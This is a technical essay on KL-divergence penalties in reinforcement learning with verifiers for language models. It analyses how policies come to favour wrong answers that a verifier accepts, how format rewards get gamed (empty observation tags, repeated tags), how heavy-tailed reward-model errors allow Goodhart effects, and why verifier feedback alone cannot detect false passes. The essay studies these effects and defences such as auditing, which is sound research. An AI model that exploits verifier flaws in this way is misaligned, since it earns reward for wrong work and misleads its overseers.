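At $\beta=0$, a policy that always gives wrong but accepted responses earns the same reward as one that is always correct. A small penalty barely discourages the first policy, which can score within 0.0023 of the filtered model on the easier prompt at $\beta=0.001$.

The penalty also discourages removing errors. Passing only with correct responses requires 0.11 nats more KL divergence than the filtered model has on the easier prompt, and 2.40 nats more on the harder one. The penalty therefore discourages removing errors most where they are most common.

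With no penalty, the wrong share depends on how training proceeds. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for a fixed 0/1 verifier that accepts every correct response. They assume exact gradient ascent on the pass rate in continuous time. Let $G$, $H$ and $N$ be the sets of correct, wrong but accepted, and rejected responses, and let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. The wrong share $\rho$ grows exactly when

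$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+\rho\,\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2>0 .$$

The left-hand term is positive when the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour wrong accepted responses, and by a larger amount. The right-hand term is never negative and increases with $\rho$, so errors that are already common tend to reinforce themselves.

In their simplest example, a softmax policy has one response of each kind and one logit per response. The log odds of a wrong response relative to a correct one change at a rate proportional to the difference between their probabilities, so whichever starts out more likely gains. When their equations are solved for the two prompts above, up to a pass rate of 99%, the wrong share falls from 10% to about 0.4% on the easier prompt and rises from 91% to about 99.9% on the harder one. Dropping the penalty therefore helps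 on the easier prompt and hurts on the harder one. Even when correct responses are the majority, if their probability is spread over a hundred different texts, a single wrong response can be more likely than any of them and eventually win.

### What happens in training

Moya and colleagues tested the analysis on bandits, problems with a single decision per prompt. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

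They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the end of each answer. They first fine-tuned it on a mixture of 30% correct, 30% wrong but accepted, and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's test answers, but only 2.2% were correct. If the fine-tuned model reproduced the mixture on each prompt, the tilted distribution would have been about half correct, so assuming a constant share of correct answers among accepted ones would have predicted this run's result poorly.

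*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies verifiers that wrongly accept responses showing a particular behaviour, such as using a certain word. It finds that the damage depends mainly on how often the behaviour appears before training and how closely it correlates with correctness. Gupta and Joshi report that one such flaw left pass@1 at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier, while another halted progress at 64.3%.

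A flaw that earned the reward only half the time did no such harm, as the penalised objective would predict at small $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, a response with an expected reward of 0.5 is upweighted by a factor of $e^{0.5/\beta} = 148$, and a correct response by a factor of 22,000.

Another experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* is harder to reconcile with the formula. The verifier accepted numerical answers within some distance of the right one. Accepting errors on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that passed, which should lower $h$, but training went worse, especially for the OLMo model. A one-sided range seems to teach a general habit of over- or underestimating. The tilted distribution doesn't capture this effect because it treats each response separately.

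Errors don't always spread. Gupta and Joshi describe training on MBPP with tests that accepted some wrong programs. The false passes inflated the reward but did not affect accuracy on held-out problems, and their probability did not grow over 800 steps.

### A bound on false passes

A limit on the KL divergence does restrict how common false passes can become, even for policies far from the optimum. Let $K=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and let $\pi_\theta(H)$ be the policy's probability of a false pass. Sorting responses into two groups, false passes and everything else, can't increase the divergence. So $K$ is at least the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities $\pi_\theta(H)$ and $h$. Pinsker's inequality says that this is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities, which gives the bound in Moya and colleagues:

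$$|\pi_\theta(H)-h|\le\sqrt{K/2}.$$

With $h=0.01$ and $K=0.02$ nats, false passes have probability at most 0.11. Solving the coin-flip inequality exactly lowers the limit to 0.036.

To keep false passes (wrong answers that the program accepts) rare, both the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, $K$, and the reference model's false-pass rate, $h$, have to be small. The reference model has $K=0$, but if $h=0.5$, it gives a false pass half the time. If $h=0.01$, a policy can produce nothing but false passes at a divergence of $-\log h$, or 4.6 nats. Over a 1,000-token response, that is less than 0.005 nats per token, which could easily look harmless on a training chart. Averaging over prompts makes the problem even harder to see, since an average of 0.02 nats per response allows one prompt in 230 to reach 4.6 nats.

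Choosing $\beta$ to guarantee a small $K$ is also impractical, because the model would then barely learn. Moya and colleagues note that exact gradient ascent never lowers the penalised objective, so a run that starts at the reference model has $K\le(1-p)/\beta$. For $p=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this limit is 9 nats, which makes the bound on false passes vacuous. Guaranteeing $K\le 0.02$ nats this way would take $\beta=45$, and the optimum would then raise the odds of passing by only about 2%.

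### What the verifier's feedback can't reveal

The bound limits the size of the change in false passes but not its direction. Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee the right direction using only the verifier's feedback. Suppose two responses pass, one correct and one wrong. If the wrong response were the correct one instead, and vice versa, the prompts, samples, rewards and gradients would all stay the same. Any method that uses only this data must therefore make the same update in both cases, and an update that suppresses the wrong response in one case suppresses the correct response in the other. For the same reason, no monitor limited to this data can detect whether false passes exist.

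The argument covers the KL penalty, which depends on the policy and the reference model but not on correctness. Moya and colleagues also apply it to two other penalties. One penalises the size of the reward gradient, which is zero if the verifier accepts everything, even if many responses are wrong. The other keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted responses near its value in the reference model. If the policy has already learned to favour the correct response, this penalty undoes the improvement.

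These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible assignment of correctness, but a penalty could still help on a particular task. If we know more about the task, for example that a real solution must handle negative inputs, we can exclude some assignments, and the impossibility argument may no longer apply.

Moya and colleagues propose *auditing* some accepted responses, which means checking whether they are really correct. Their method uses the audits to estimate which parameter changes make false passes more likely, then adjusts the parameters in the opposite direction. It first removes any part of this correction that would change how fast the pass rate grows, so that probability moves from wrong accepted responses to correct ones. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The theoretical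 guarantee holds only if the audits cover the false passes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pull of the reward. Estimates from few audits can also be noisy.

Audits can also guide repairs to the verifier, which lower $h$ directly. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which repairing the 18 worst test suites roughly halved the false-pass probability. In the two-prompt example, halving $h$ would lower the wrong share from 10% to 5% on the easier prompt, but only from 91% to 83% on the harder one.

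### Random errors

The constant share applies when a response always gets the same verdict. If the verifier instead makes a fresh random error each time, no response can rely on being wrongly accepted. Let $a$ be the probability that it accepts a correct response and $b$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Expected rewards are then $a$ and $b$, so the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of being correct by $e^{(a-b)/\beta}$. If the same verdicts are fixed, with $a$ and $b$ now the accepted fractions under the reference model, the multiplier is

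$$\frac{1+a\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}{1+b\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)},$$

which never exceeds $a/b$ when $a>b$. With random errors at the same rates as in the two examples, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ would be correct 99.9% of the time on the easier prompt and 95% on the harder one, instead of 90% and 9%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion for GRPO without a penalty. In their idealised model, the policy becomes fully correct when $a>b$, although noise slows learning, and fully wrong when $a<b$. They confirmed this change of direction by adding noise to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Python tasks. With a KL penalty, random noise also lowers the final accuracy, because it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a-b$.

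*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for random errors by rescaling the reward so that its average equals true correctness, which works if the error rates are known. But when the errors are fixed, the rescaled reward still takes only two values, one for acceptance and one for rejection. Under the penalised objective, the correction is then equivalent to choosing a smaller $\beta$, and the wrong share stays at $h/(c+h)$.

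### Errors with no upper limit

A learned reward model's scores may have no upper limit, so its errors can be arbitrarily large, unlike those of a 0/1 verifier. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a reward that is the sum of true utility and an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. They prove that, in this case, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while their true utility is no better than the reference model's.

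A policy can gain reward while staying close to the reference model by producing extreme scores very rarely. Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A policy that raises the probability of a score above 10,000 to one in a thousand gains about 10 in expected reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. Raising the probability of a score above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with 0.0003 nats. No positive $\beta$ prevents this, and $Z$ is infinite, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

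With a 0/1 reward, Pinsker's inequality implies that a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the expected reward by at most 0.1, and this limit shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. That case may also be uncommon with learned rewards. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, and using the best input from an adversarial search 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 nats and raise the expected reward by less than 0.03.

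"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit. The paper calls independence doubtful in practice, and it clearly fails for a verifier, since only a wrong response can be falsely accepted. With a 0/1 reward, weakening the penalty can raise accuracy only to $c/(c+h)$, where $c$ and $h$ are the reference model's probabilities of giving a correct response that is accepted and a wrong response that is accepted.

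## DAPO and other recipes that drop the KL term

DAPO (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University released it in March 2025 with its code and training data. The team applied RL to Qwen2.5-32B directly after pretraining. Their first attempt, with ordinary GRPO, reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for RL on the same model. The full DAPO recipe reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek used.

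The reward is +1 if the final answer is right and −1 otherwise. After GRPO's normalisation, these values give the same advantages as 1 and 0. To make checking easier, the team had a language model rewrite about 17,000 problems so that every answer is an integer. For example, the original answer to one problem was $11-2\sqrt6$. The model added that this answer has the form $k-m\sqrt n$ and changed the required answer to $k+m+n$, which is 19.

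### Four changes to GRPO

*Clip-Higher* raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.2. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability reaches 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. Yu and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly under the 0.2 limit, until some groups contained nearly identical responses. The higher limit kept the samples more varied.

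*Dynamic sampling* discards every prompt on which all 16 responses pass or all fail, and draws more prompts until the batch is full. The responses to such a prompt all have zero advantage, so only a KL penalty could produce a gradient from them. If a recipe kept the penalty, dynamic sampling would therefore remove much of its influence on very easy and very hard prompts.

DAPO's *token-level loss* gives every token in the group equal weight. GRPO instead averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token one.

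*Overlong reward shaping* deals with responses that hit the length limit of 20,480 tokens. Treating them all as failures can punish sound reasoning for being long. DAPO first excluded cut-off responses from the loss, then added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at the limit. A correct response of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1.

Yu and colleagues added the changes one at a time and averaged accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

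| Configuration | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 30 |
| + excluding cut-off responses | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + length penalty | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

No row of the table isolates the removal of the KL term. The paper's formula for GRPO includes the penalty, but its description of the baseline doesn't give a coefficient. Either the baseline had a penalty and one of the later rows combines its removal with another change, or the whole table compares runs without a penalty. In both cases, the 20-point gain is not evidence that dropping the term helped. The test also has only 30 problems, so the one-point gain from the token-level loss amounts to less than a third of a problem.

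### The argument for removing the penalty

The paper's case against the KL term takes up one short paragraph. When RL uses human preferences, Yu and colleagues argue, the aim is to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it began. A model that learns long reasoning can move far away, so the restriction is unnecessary. They then explain that they use a rule-based reward because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

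- The penalty exists to keep a model near its starting point.
- Long reasoning has to take the model far from that point.
- A rule-based reward stays reliable at any distance, so the model needs no protection from it.

If all three are true, the penalty has a drawback and no benefit. The paper makes only the weaker claim that the model *can* move far from the reference model. If a penalty would limit that movement, removing it changes the result, but one still has to show that the change is an improvement.

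### What else the penalty does

The KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. With a 0/1 reward, it also breaks the tie between policies that always pass, and it contains an entropy bonus. DAPO drops the penalty, so it loses the tie-breaking and the entropy bonus. It then needs Clip-Higher to stop entropy from collapsing.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report from NVIDIA, compares these two ways of preserving entropy. Under GRPO without a KL penalty, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. A penalty with $\beta=0.0001$, Clip-Higher, and an entropy bonus that switches on below a target level each reduced the problem somewhat. The report plots the comparison but gives no final values. The team used Clip-Higher and the penalty together.

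Such a small coefficient can have an effect because collapse onto a single long response produces a large KL divergence from the reference model. At 5,000 tokens and 0.3 nats per token, the divergence is about 1,500 nats and the penalty is 0.15.

The penalty may also protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Dymetman notes that at $\beta=0$ the objective makes no reference to the starting model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a KL term against forgetting that compares the trained and reference models on correct responses. In its tests on Qwen3-1.7B, the part of the term that preserves the distribution over correct responses was essential for retaining existing abilities. The paper suggests that forgetting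 came more from changes in which correct responses the model favoured than from a uniform fall in correctness. If so, which correct responses the model favours matters for later tasks, even though the verifier rewards them all equally.

However, training without a KL penalty doesn't always cause forgetting. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same Qwen2.5-32B model with PPO and no KL term. Its score rose from 83.3 to 84.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 55.1 to 74.4 on the harder MMLU-Pro. These tests can detect lost knowledge but not, say, a decline in the quality of the model's prose.

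### How far long reasoning has to move

For a single prompt, the policy does not have to move very far from the reference model to always pass. If the reference pass rate $p$ is one in a million, always passing requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats ($-\log p$), or less than 0.003 nats per token over a 5,000-token response. At $\beta=0.001$ the penalty would be 0.014, which is tiny compared with a reward of 1 for passing.

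The KL penalty can also be small when a policy adopts a new style of reasoning. Suppose the reference model writes a long, self-checking and correct solution once in a trillion attempts. A policy that writes only such solutions, in the same relative proportions as the reference model, has a KL divergence of 27.6 nats from it. At $\beta=0.001$, the penalty is less than 0.03.

The argument for a large divergence therefore has to be based on how networks learn in practice. Training changes many next-token probabilities a little, including at points that don't affect the answer, and these changes add up over long responses. An average change of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens and 200 nats over 10,000. At $\beta=0.001$ the penalties are 0.01 and 0.2, so the KL term favours shorter responses.

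Habits learned on one prompt also carry over to others. On a prompt with a 95% pass rate, perfect accuracy requires a divergence of only 0.05 nats and can add at most 0.05 to the reward. If the policy learns to check its work at length on hard prompts and does the same on this one, the divergence might be 20 nats. The KL penalty would then be 0.02 at $\beta=0.001$ and 0.2 at $\beta=0.01$. If the training set has enough easy prompts, the larger coefficient could block a habit that helps mainly on the hard ones.

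Experiments that report response length fit this account. Hu and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter runs with the KL penalty in the loss, with it in the reward, and without it. The run without it had the best average score on three benchmarks and the longest responses, although the paper reports these results only as curves. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that one of its methods did better at $\beta=0.0001$ than at $\beta=0.001$, again with longer responses. Neither experiment shows that the extra length caused the improvement.

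These results and calculations favour a weak penalty over a strong one, but they don't show that the best coefficient is zero. At $\beta=0.0001$, even a divergence of 200 nats adds a penalty of only 0.02.

*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a reverse KL penalty stops a model from exploring reasoning outside the reference model's support, the set of responses to which the reference model gives positive probability. The paper uses forward KL instead. Strictly speaking, a language model gives every response positive probability, so nothing is outside its support. Very rare responses are hard to learn mainly because training almost never samples them, and removing the penalty doesn't change that at the start of training.

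### Whether a rule-based reward needs protection

The claim that a rule-based reward needs no KL penalty is best supported when the rule is exact. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained models on an arithmetic puzzle using PPO with $\beta=0$. When a program computed the true result, performance rose throughout training. With a learned reward model, performance rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its initial level, as the policy found responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. The paper found no value of $\beta$ that fixed this, because a strong penalty prevented learning and a weak one allowed the decline.

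Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems without a KL penalty, using either test results or the model's own confidence as the reward. Under the confidence rewards, average response length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps, and entropy fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21. Under the test-based reward, length stayed near 5,300 tokens and entropy was 0.92, so training did not collapse over these 100 steps even without a penalty. Because every run omitted the penalty, the experiment did not test whether a penalty would have prevented the collapse under confidence rewards.

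Real verifiers are less exact than the rule in a puzzle, and they sometimes accept wrong answers. DAPO's rewritten problems can introduce such errors. If the correct answer is $11-2\sqrt6$ and the rewritten problem asks for the sum $11+2+6=19$, a model that derives $10-3\sqrt6$ also reports $10+3+6=19$ and earns the full reward, and a KL penalty wouldn't correct this mistake.

Rules about format are easier to exploit. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trained models to answer questions about scenes and rewarded them for putting their observations and answer in separate tags. Some responses left the observation section empty. When the team added a reward for length, some responses merely repeated the empty tags.

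Even a perfect verifier scores only responses to the training prompts. Yu and colleagues report that the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems, which they interpret as overfitting. They don't report a run with a KL penalty, so it is unknown whether one would have reduced the overfitting.

### The cost of a reference model

Dropping the KL term also saves memory and computation. Hu and colleagues give saving computation and avoiding another coefficient to tune as reasons for dropping it, though they don't measure how much computation it saves.

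A rough calculation suggests that the reference model adds modestly to the memory needed for training. At two bytes per parameter, a reference model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB, most of the memory of one 80 GB processor. A policy of the same size needs about 512 GB, at a typical 16 bytes per parameter, because training also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. The reference model therefore adds about an eighth, and it can stay in ordinary computer memory until the training program needs it.

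The reference model must process every sampled response once to compute its log-probabilities. This takes about a third of the arithmetic of a gradient update, which requires a forward pass and a backward pass with roughly twice as much arithmetic. Generating the responses usually takes longer than either the reference pass or the update. If generation takes 70% of the time and updates take 30%, the reference model adds about 10% to the length of a run.

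PPO's value network needs its own gradients and optimiser state, so if it is as large as the policy, it takes up about eight times as much memory as the reference model. Hu and colleagues kept a separate value network while dropping the KL term, so saving memory can't have been their main concern. The reference model takes even less memory in LoRA training, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Switching off the additions recovers the reference model, which therefore requires an extra pass but no second stored copy.

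### Who dropped the term and who kept it

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo as recipes without a KL loss. Light-R1, Logic-RL and DeepSeek-R1 itself used one and also reported substantial improvements. The recipes differ in data, model and algorithm as well, so the success of any one of them is weak evidence about the effect of the KL penalty.

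The table gives the coefficients and reasons from recipes that explain their choice.

| Recipe | Starting model | $\beta$ | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained only | 0 | A model that learns long reasoning can move far from its start |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, pretrained only | 0 | Better scores, less computation and tuning |
| Skywork-OR1 | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | The penalty pulled the policy back and scores stalled |
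| Liu and colleagues | 1.5B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0001 | Stability and entropy |
| *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | Vision-language model | Positive; 0.0001 is enough | Training easily collapsed without it |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek's own model | Weak or 0 for mathematics | Mathematics often benefits |

To explain the disagreement, Liu and colleagues suggest that the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to models that have had only pretraining. Such a model has to change a lot to reason at length. Their model had already learned to do so by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so keeping it near the reference model was more useful.

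The *distilled* models in the table, which learned from a stronger model's output, don't all fit this explanation. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test on a 7-billion-parameter model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The team trained a first stage with $\beta=0.001$, then continued from the result with either the same coefficient or zero. With the penalty, the policy's divergence from the original model fell rapidly toward zero, and its AIME 2024 score improved little from then on. The team therefore set $\beta=0$ in every stage for its released models. Hu and colleagues also found that a Llama model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples trained best without the penalty.

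The Skywork result is surprising given the penalised objective. At $\beta=0.001$, the optimum multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1000}$, so it is far from the reference model on any prompt that the model often fails. If the policy returned to its starting point, the cause was probably the training process, not the location of the optimum. Gradients from the reward may be noisy and partly cancel, while the penalty pushes the policy in the same direction at every step. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients by their recent size, so a small but steady push can have a considerable effect.

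Besides starting from a different model, Liu and colleagues used a coefficient ten times smaller than Skywork's, a smaller network and a wider range of tasks. They also found that the penalty could dominate the loss in long runs, and they periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Their success therefore supports a very weak penalty toward a regularly updated reference model, rather than one toward the original model.

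By 2026, many researchers set $\beta=0$ in their experiments without arguing for it. Qu and colleagues say they follow recent work and cite DAPO. Jin and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, as did Chaudhry. Such agreement adds little evidence for dropping the penalty when papers are copying a default. Venkatkrishna and colleagues, however, kept a small penalty.

### Experiments that vary only β

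The best evidence on the effect of removing the KL penalty comes from pairs of runs that differ only in that penalty, but few papers report numbers for such pairs. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports them for GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, where removing the penalty raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks from 53.4% to 54.0%. Removing it had the opposite effect on the paper's own method.

In Lee and colleagues' runs on competition mathematics, the difference was also about a point, but the runs with the penalty scored higher. Only Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean experiment shows a large difference. Its strong penalty preserved coverage but lowered accuracy on a single attempt. All three experiments used much smaller models than DAPO's, so none tests the penalty in the conditions for which Yu and colleagues rejected it.

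Other comparisons report whether the KL term helped, but without comparable figures. The visual-spatial experiments are the clearest case for keeping it, since training easily collapsed without it and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The paper suggests that the nature of its task may be the reason. Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, which learned from old samples, were also unstable without a KL penalty, but their model that predicted the inputs and outputs of code did better without one.

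*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards when $\beta=0$, where $\beta$ multiplies the divergence from the policy that generated the batch. This penalty differs from the KL term that DAPO drops. It stabilised repeated updates on the same samples but did not keep the policy near a fixed reference model.

Before DAPO, *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that its method still worked well on GSM8K without a KL penalty ($\beta=0$), and that performance dropped more at $\beta=0.1$. Earlier work by Luong and colleagues had warned of collapse without a penalty. The reverse-curriculum paper suggests that its method was safer because the model did not always have to search for a solution from scratch, which would make the need for a penalty depend on how hard exploration is.

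*Echo Chamber* (2025) shows why accuracy alone may be a poor way to compare KL coefficients. It trained 150-million-parameter models whose pretraining data contained mathematical solutions in several formats. Accuracy was similar with $\beta=0$ and $\beta=0.001$, and in both cases the models converged on one format, short programs in the style of the TinyGSM dataset. A higher coefficient prevented this. The models probably converged at $\beta=0.001$ because abandoning a format adds only a few nats of divergence, so even a very slight advantage in pass rate outweighs the penalty.

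## What keeps the policy near the reference model without a penalty

When $\beta=0$, every policy that always passes has the same expected reward. The one that training approaches depends on where training starts and how each update moves probability. Some researchers find that RL without a penalty disturbs a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. Others find that the model stops giving most of the correct answers it used to give, and both can be true of the same run.

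### One objective, two update rules

Suppose the reference model gives one correct response, A, a probability of 0.10, another correct response, B, a probability of 0.05, and a single failing response the remaining 0.85. The filtered model gives A 0.667 and B 0.333, so A is still twice as likely as B.

An *exponentiated* update, also called mirror descent, multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A and B earn the same reward, so they get the same factor and the ratio of their probabilities stays at two to one. With $\eta=1$, each update multiplies the odds of passing by 2.72, and the pass rate is above 0.999 after ten updates. The policy approaches the filtered model even though the objective has no KL term.

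Plain gradient ascent behaves differently. For a softmax policy with one logit $z_y$ per response, the update is

$$\Delta z_y=\eta\,\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-J\big),$$

where $J$ is the current pass rate. At the start, A's logit rises by $0.10\times0.85=0.085$ times the learning rate, and B's by half as much. The factor $\pi(y)$ favours the likelier response, and A's growing lead makes the next difference larger. For very small steps, the ratio changes at the rate

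$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\big(\pi(A)-\pi(B)\big)(1-J).$$

Solving these equations gives the following path.

| Pass rate | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (start) | 0.100 | 0.050 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.380 | 0.120 | 3.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.791 | 0.109 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.946 | 0.044 | 21.5 |

B becomes more likely at first, but by the time the pass rate reaches 99%, B is less likely than it was before training. In the limit, its probability goes to zero.

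Both rules increase the same expected reward, but they measure the size of a step differently. Gradient ascent follows the steepest direction for a given change in the logits, while the exponentiated update takes the best step for a given KL divergence.

A language model has logits for tokens, not for whole responses, and this can change the result. Suppose the logits at each position are separate, and A and B share a first token that the failing response doesn't. Both continuations after that token pass, so neither is better than average and the gradient there is zero. Training only makes the shared first token more likely, and A stays twice as likely as B. If all three responses start with different tokens, the table applies. Whether plain gradient ascent drops a correct answer therefore depends on where the answers branch and, in a real network, on how they share parameters.

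### Does expected return cause collapse?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the softmax formula for any number of outcomes. It concludes that maximising expected return makes collapse inevitable, regardless of the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm.

The proof supports a narrower claim, about gradient ascent on a softmax over outcomes. The exponentiated update maximises the same expected return but keeps the ratio between the probabilities of tied outcomes constant. The paper's abstract describes a log ratio that grows linearly with the difference in reward, which is how the exponentiated update behaves. The theorem contains an extra factor, $\pi(y)$, which separates A from B.

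Sinha and colleagues also argue that a KL penalty only opposes the collapse. In the example, however, the penalised objective has a single optimum for any positive $\beta$, and at that optimum A is twice as likely as B. Exact training would eventually restore that ratio, although the penalty's pull is weak when $\beta$ is small.

The proposed remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The expected update for a logit becomes $r(y)-\pi(y)R$, where $R$ is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. In the example $R=2$, so A's logit initially rises by 0.8 times the learning rate and B's by 0.9 times the learning rate. The policy settles where probability is proportional to reward, which gives A and B 0.5 each. The result is a uniform distribution over correct outcomes, regardless of their relative probabilities under the reference model.

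The method counts outcomes, such as the causal graph that a response proposes, rather than texts, because a uniform distribution over all correct texts would produce mostly bizarre ones. It estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. On a mathematics problem with one right answer, every correct response has the same outcome and gets the same scaling. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the scaling, so the method does nothing to preserve different ways of reaching the answer.

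It works well where correct outcomes can be listed. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, and measured what share of those answers appeared in samples from the trained model.

| Task | GRPO (%) | GRPO with inverse probability scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5 | 60.7 |

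Both methods had a KL penalty toward the starting model, so these runs don't test what happens at $\beta=0$. The paper doesn't report the starting model's recovery rate, so it's unclear how much of GRPO's low coverage came from training. The method was also sensitive to group size. With the same limit on the scaling, recovery on causal graphs was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with 32 and 42.2% with 64.

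### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied the decline of abilities unrelated to the training task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The RL runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, while the supervised runs used correct solutions from other models. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and older abilities, such as general knowledge and coding.

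RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with a greater loss of older abilities, and the difference was largest in mathematics.

To find out why, they built a problem small enough to train hundreds of models to convergence. A network sees a handwritten digit and is correct if it names any digit of the same parity, so an image of a 4 has five correct answers. Forgetting is the loss of accuracy on a second task, classifying pictures of clothing. The forward KL from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the digit task, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The $R^2$ was 0.93 for reverse KL and at most 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language-model experiments, the $R^2$ for forward KL was 0.71.

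They also tested whether the training method matters once the target distribution is fixed. They used ordinary supervised training on labels sampled from the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model, which is the filtered model. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained with RL. A model given supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model forgot roughly as much as with RL. In this setting, forgetting depended more on the distribution a model learned than on the training algorithm.

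In a further comparison on chemistry questions, REINFORCE without a baseline, which learns only from passing samples, behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which learns from fixed sets of good and bad answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that RL stays close to its starting model because it samples from the current policy, not because it learns from failures. They don't know why a larger shift on one task damages performance on another.

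### What the theorem behind RL's Razor assumes

The paper also offers a proof that policy gradients converge to whichever always-passing policy has the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. The proof treats training as expectation-maximisation, which alternates between filtering and fitting, as repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning does.

The result requires three assumptions:

- The policies form an exponential family, a class that includes a softmax with one logit per response but not neural networks in general.
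- Some policy in the family always passes.
- Each fitting step is exact, or the errors over all steps have a finite sum.

The second assumption conflicts with the proof's requirement that every policy give every response positive probability. If some responses fail, such a policy can't always pass, so the result makes sense only as a statement about a limit.

In the two-response example, the third assumption excludes ordinary gradient steps. An exact fit reaches the filtered model in one round, but one gradient step covers only part of the distance. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps, so the errors have an infinite sum. The policy then ends with all its probability on A, at a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, compared with 1.90 nats for the filtered model.

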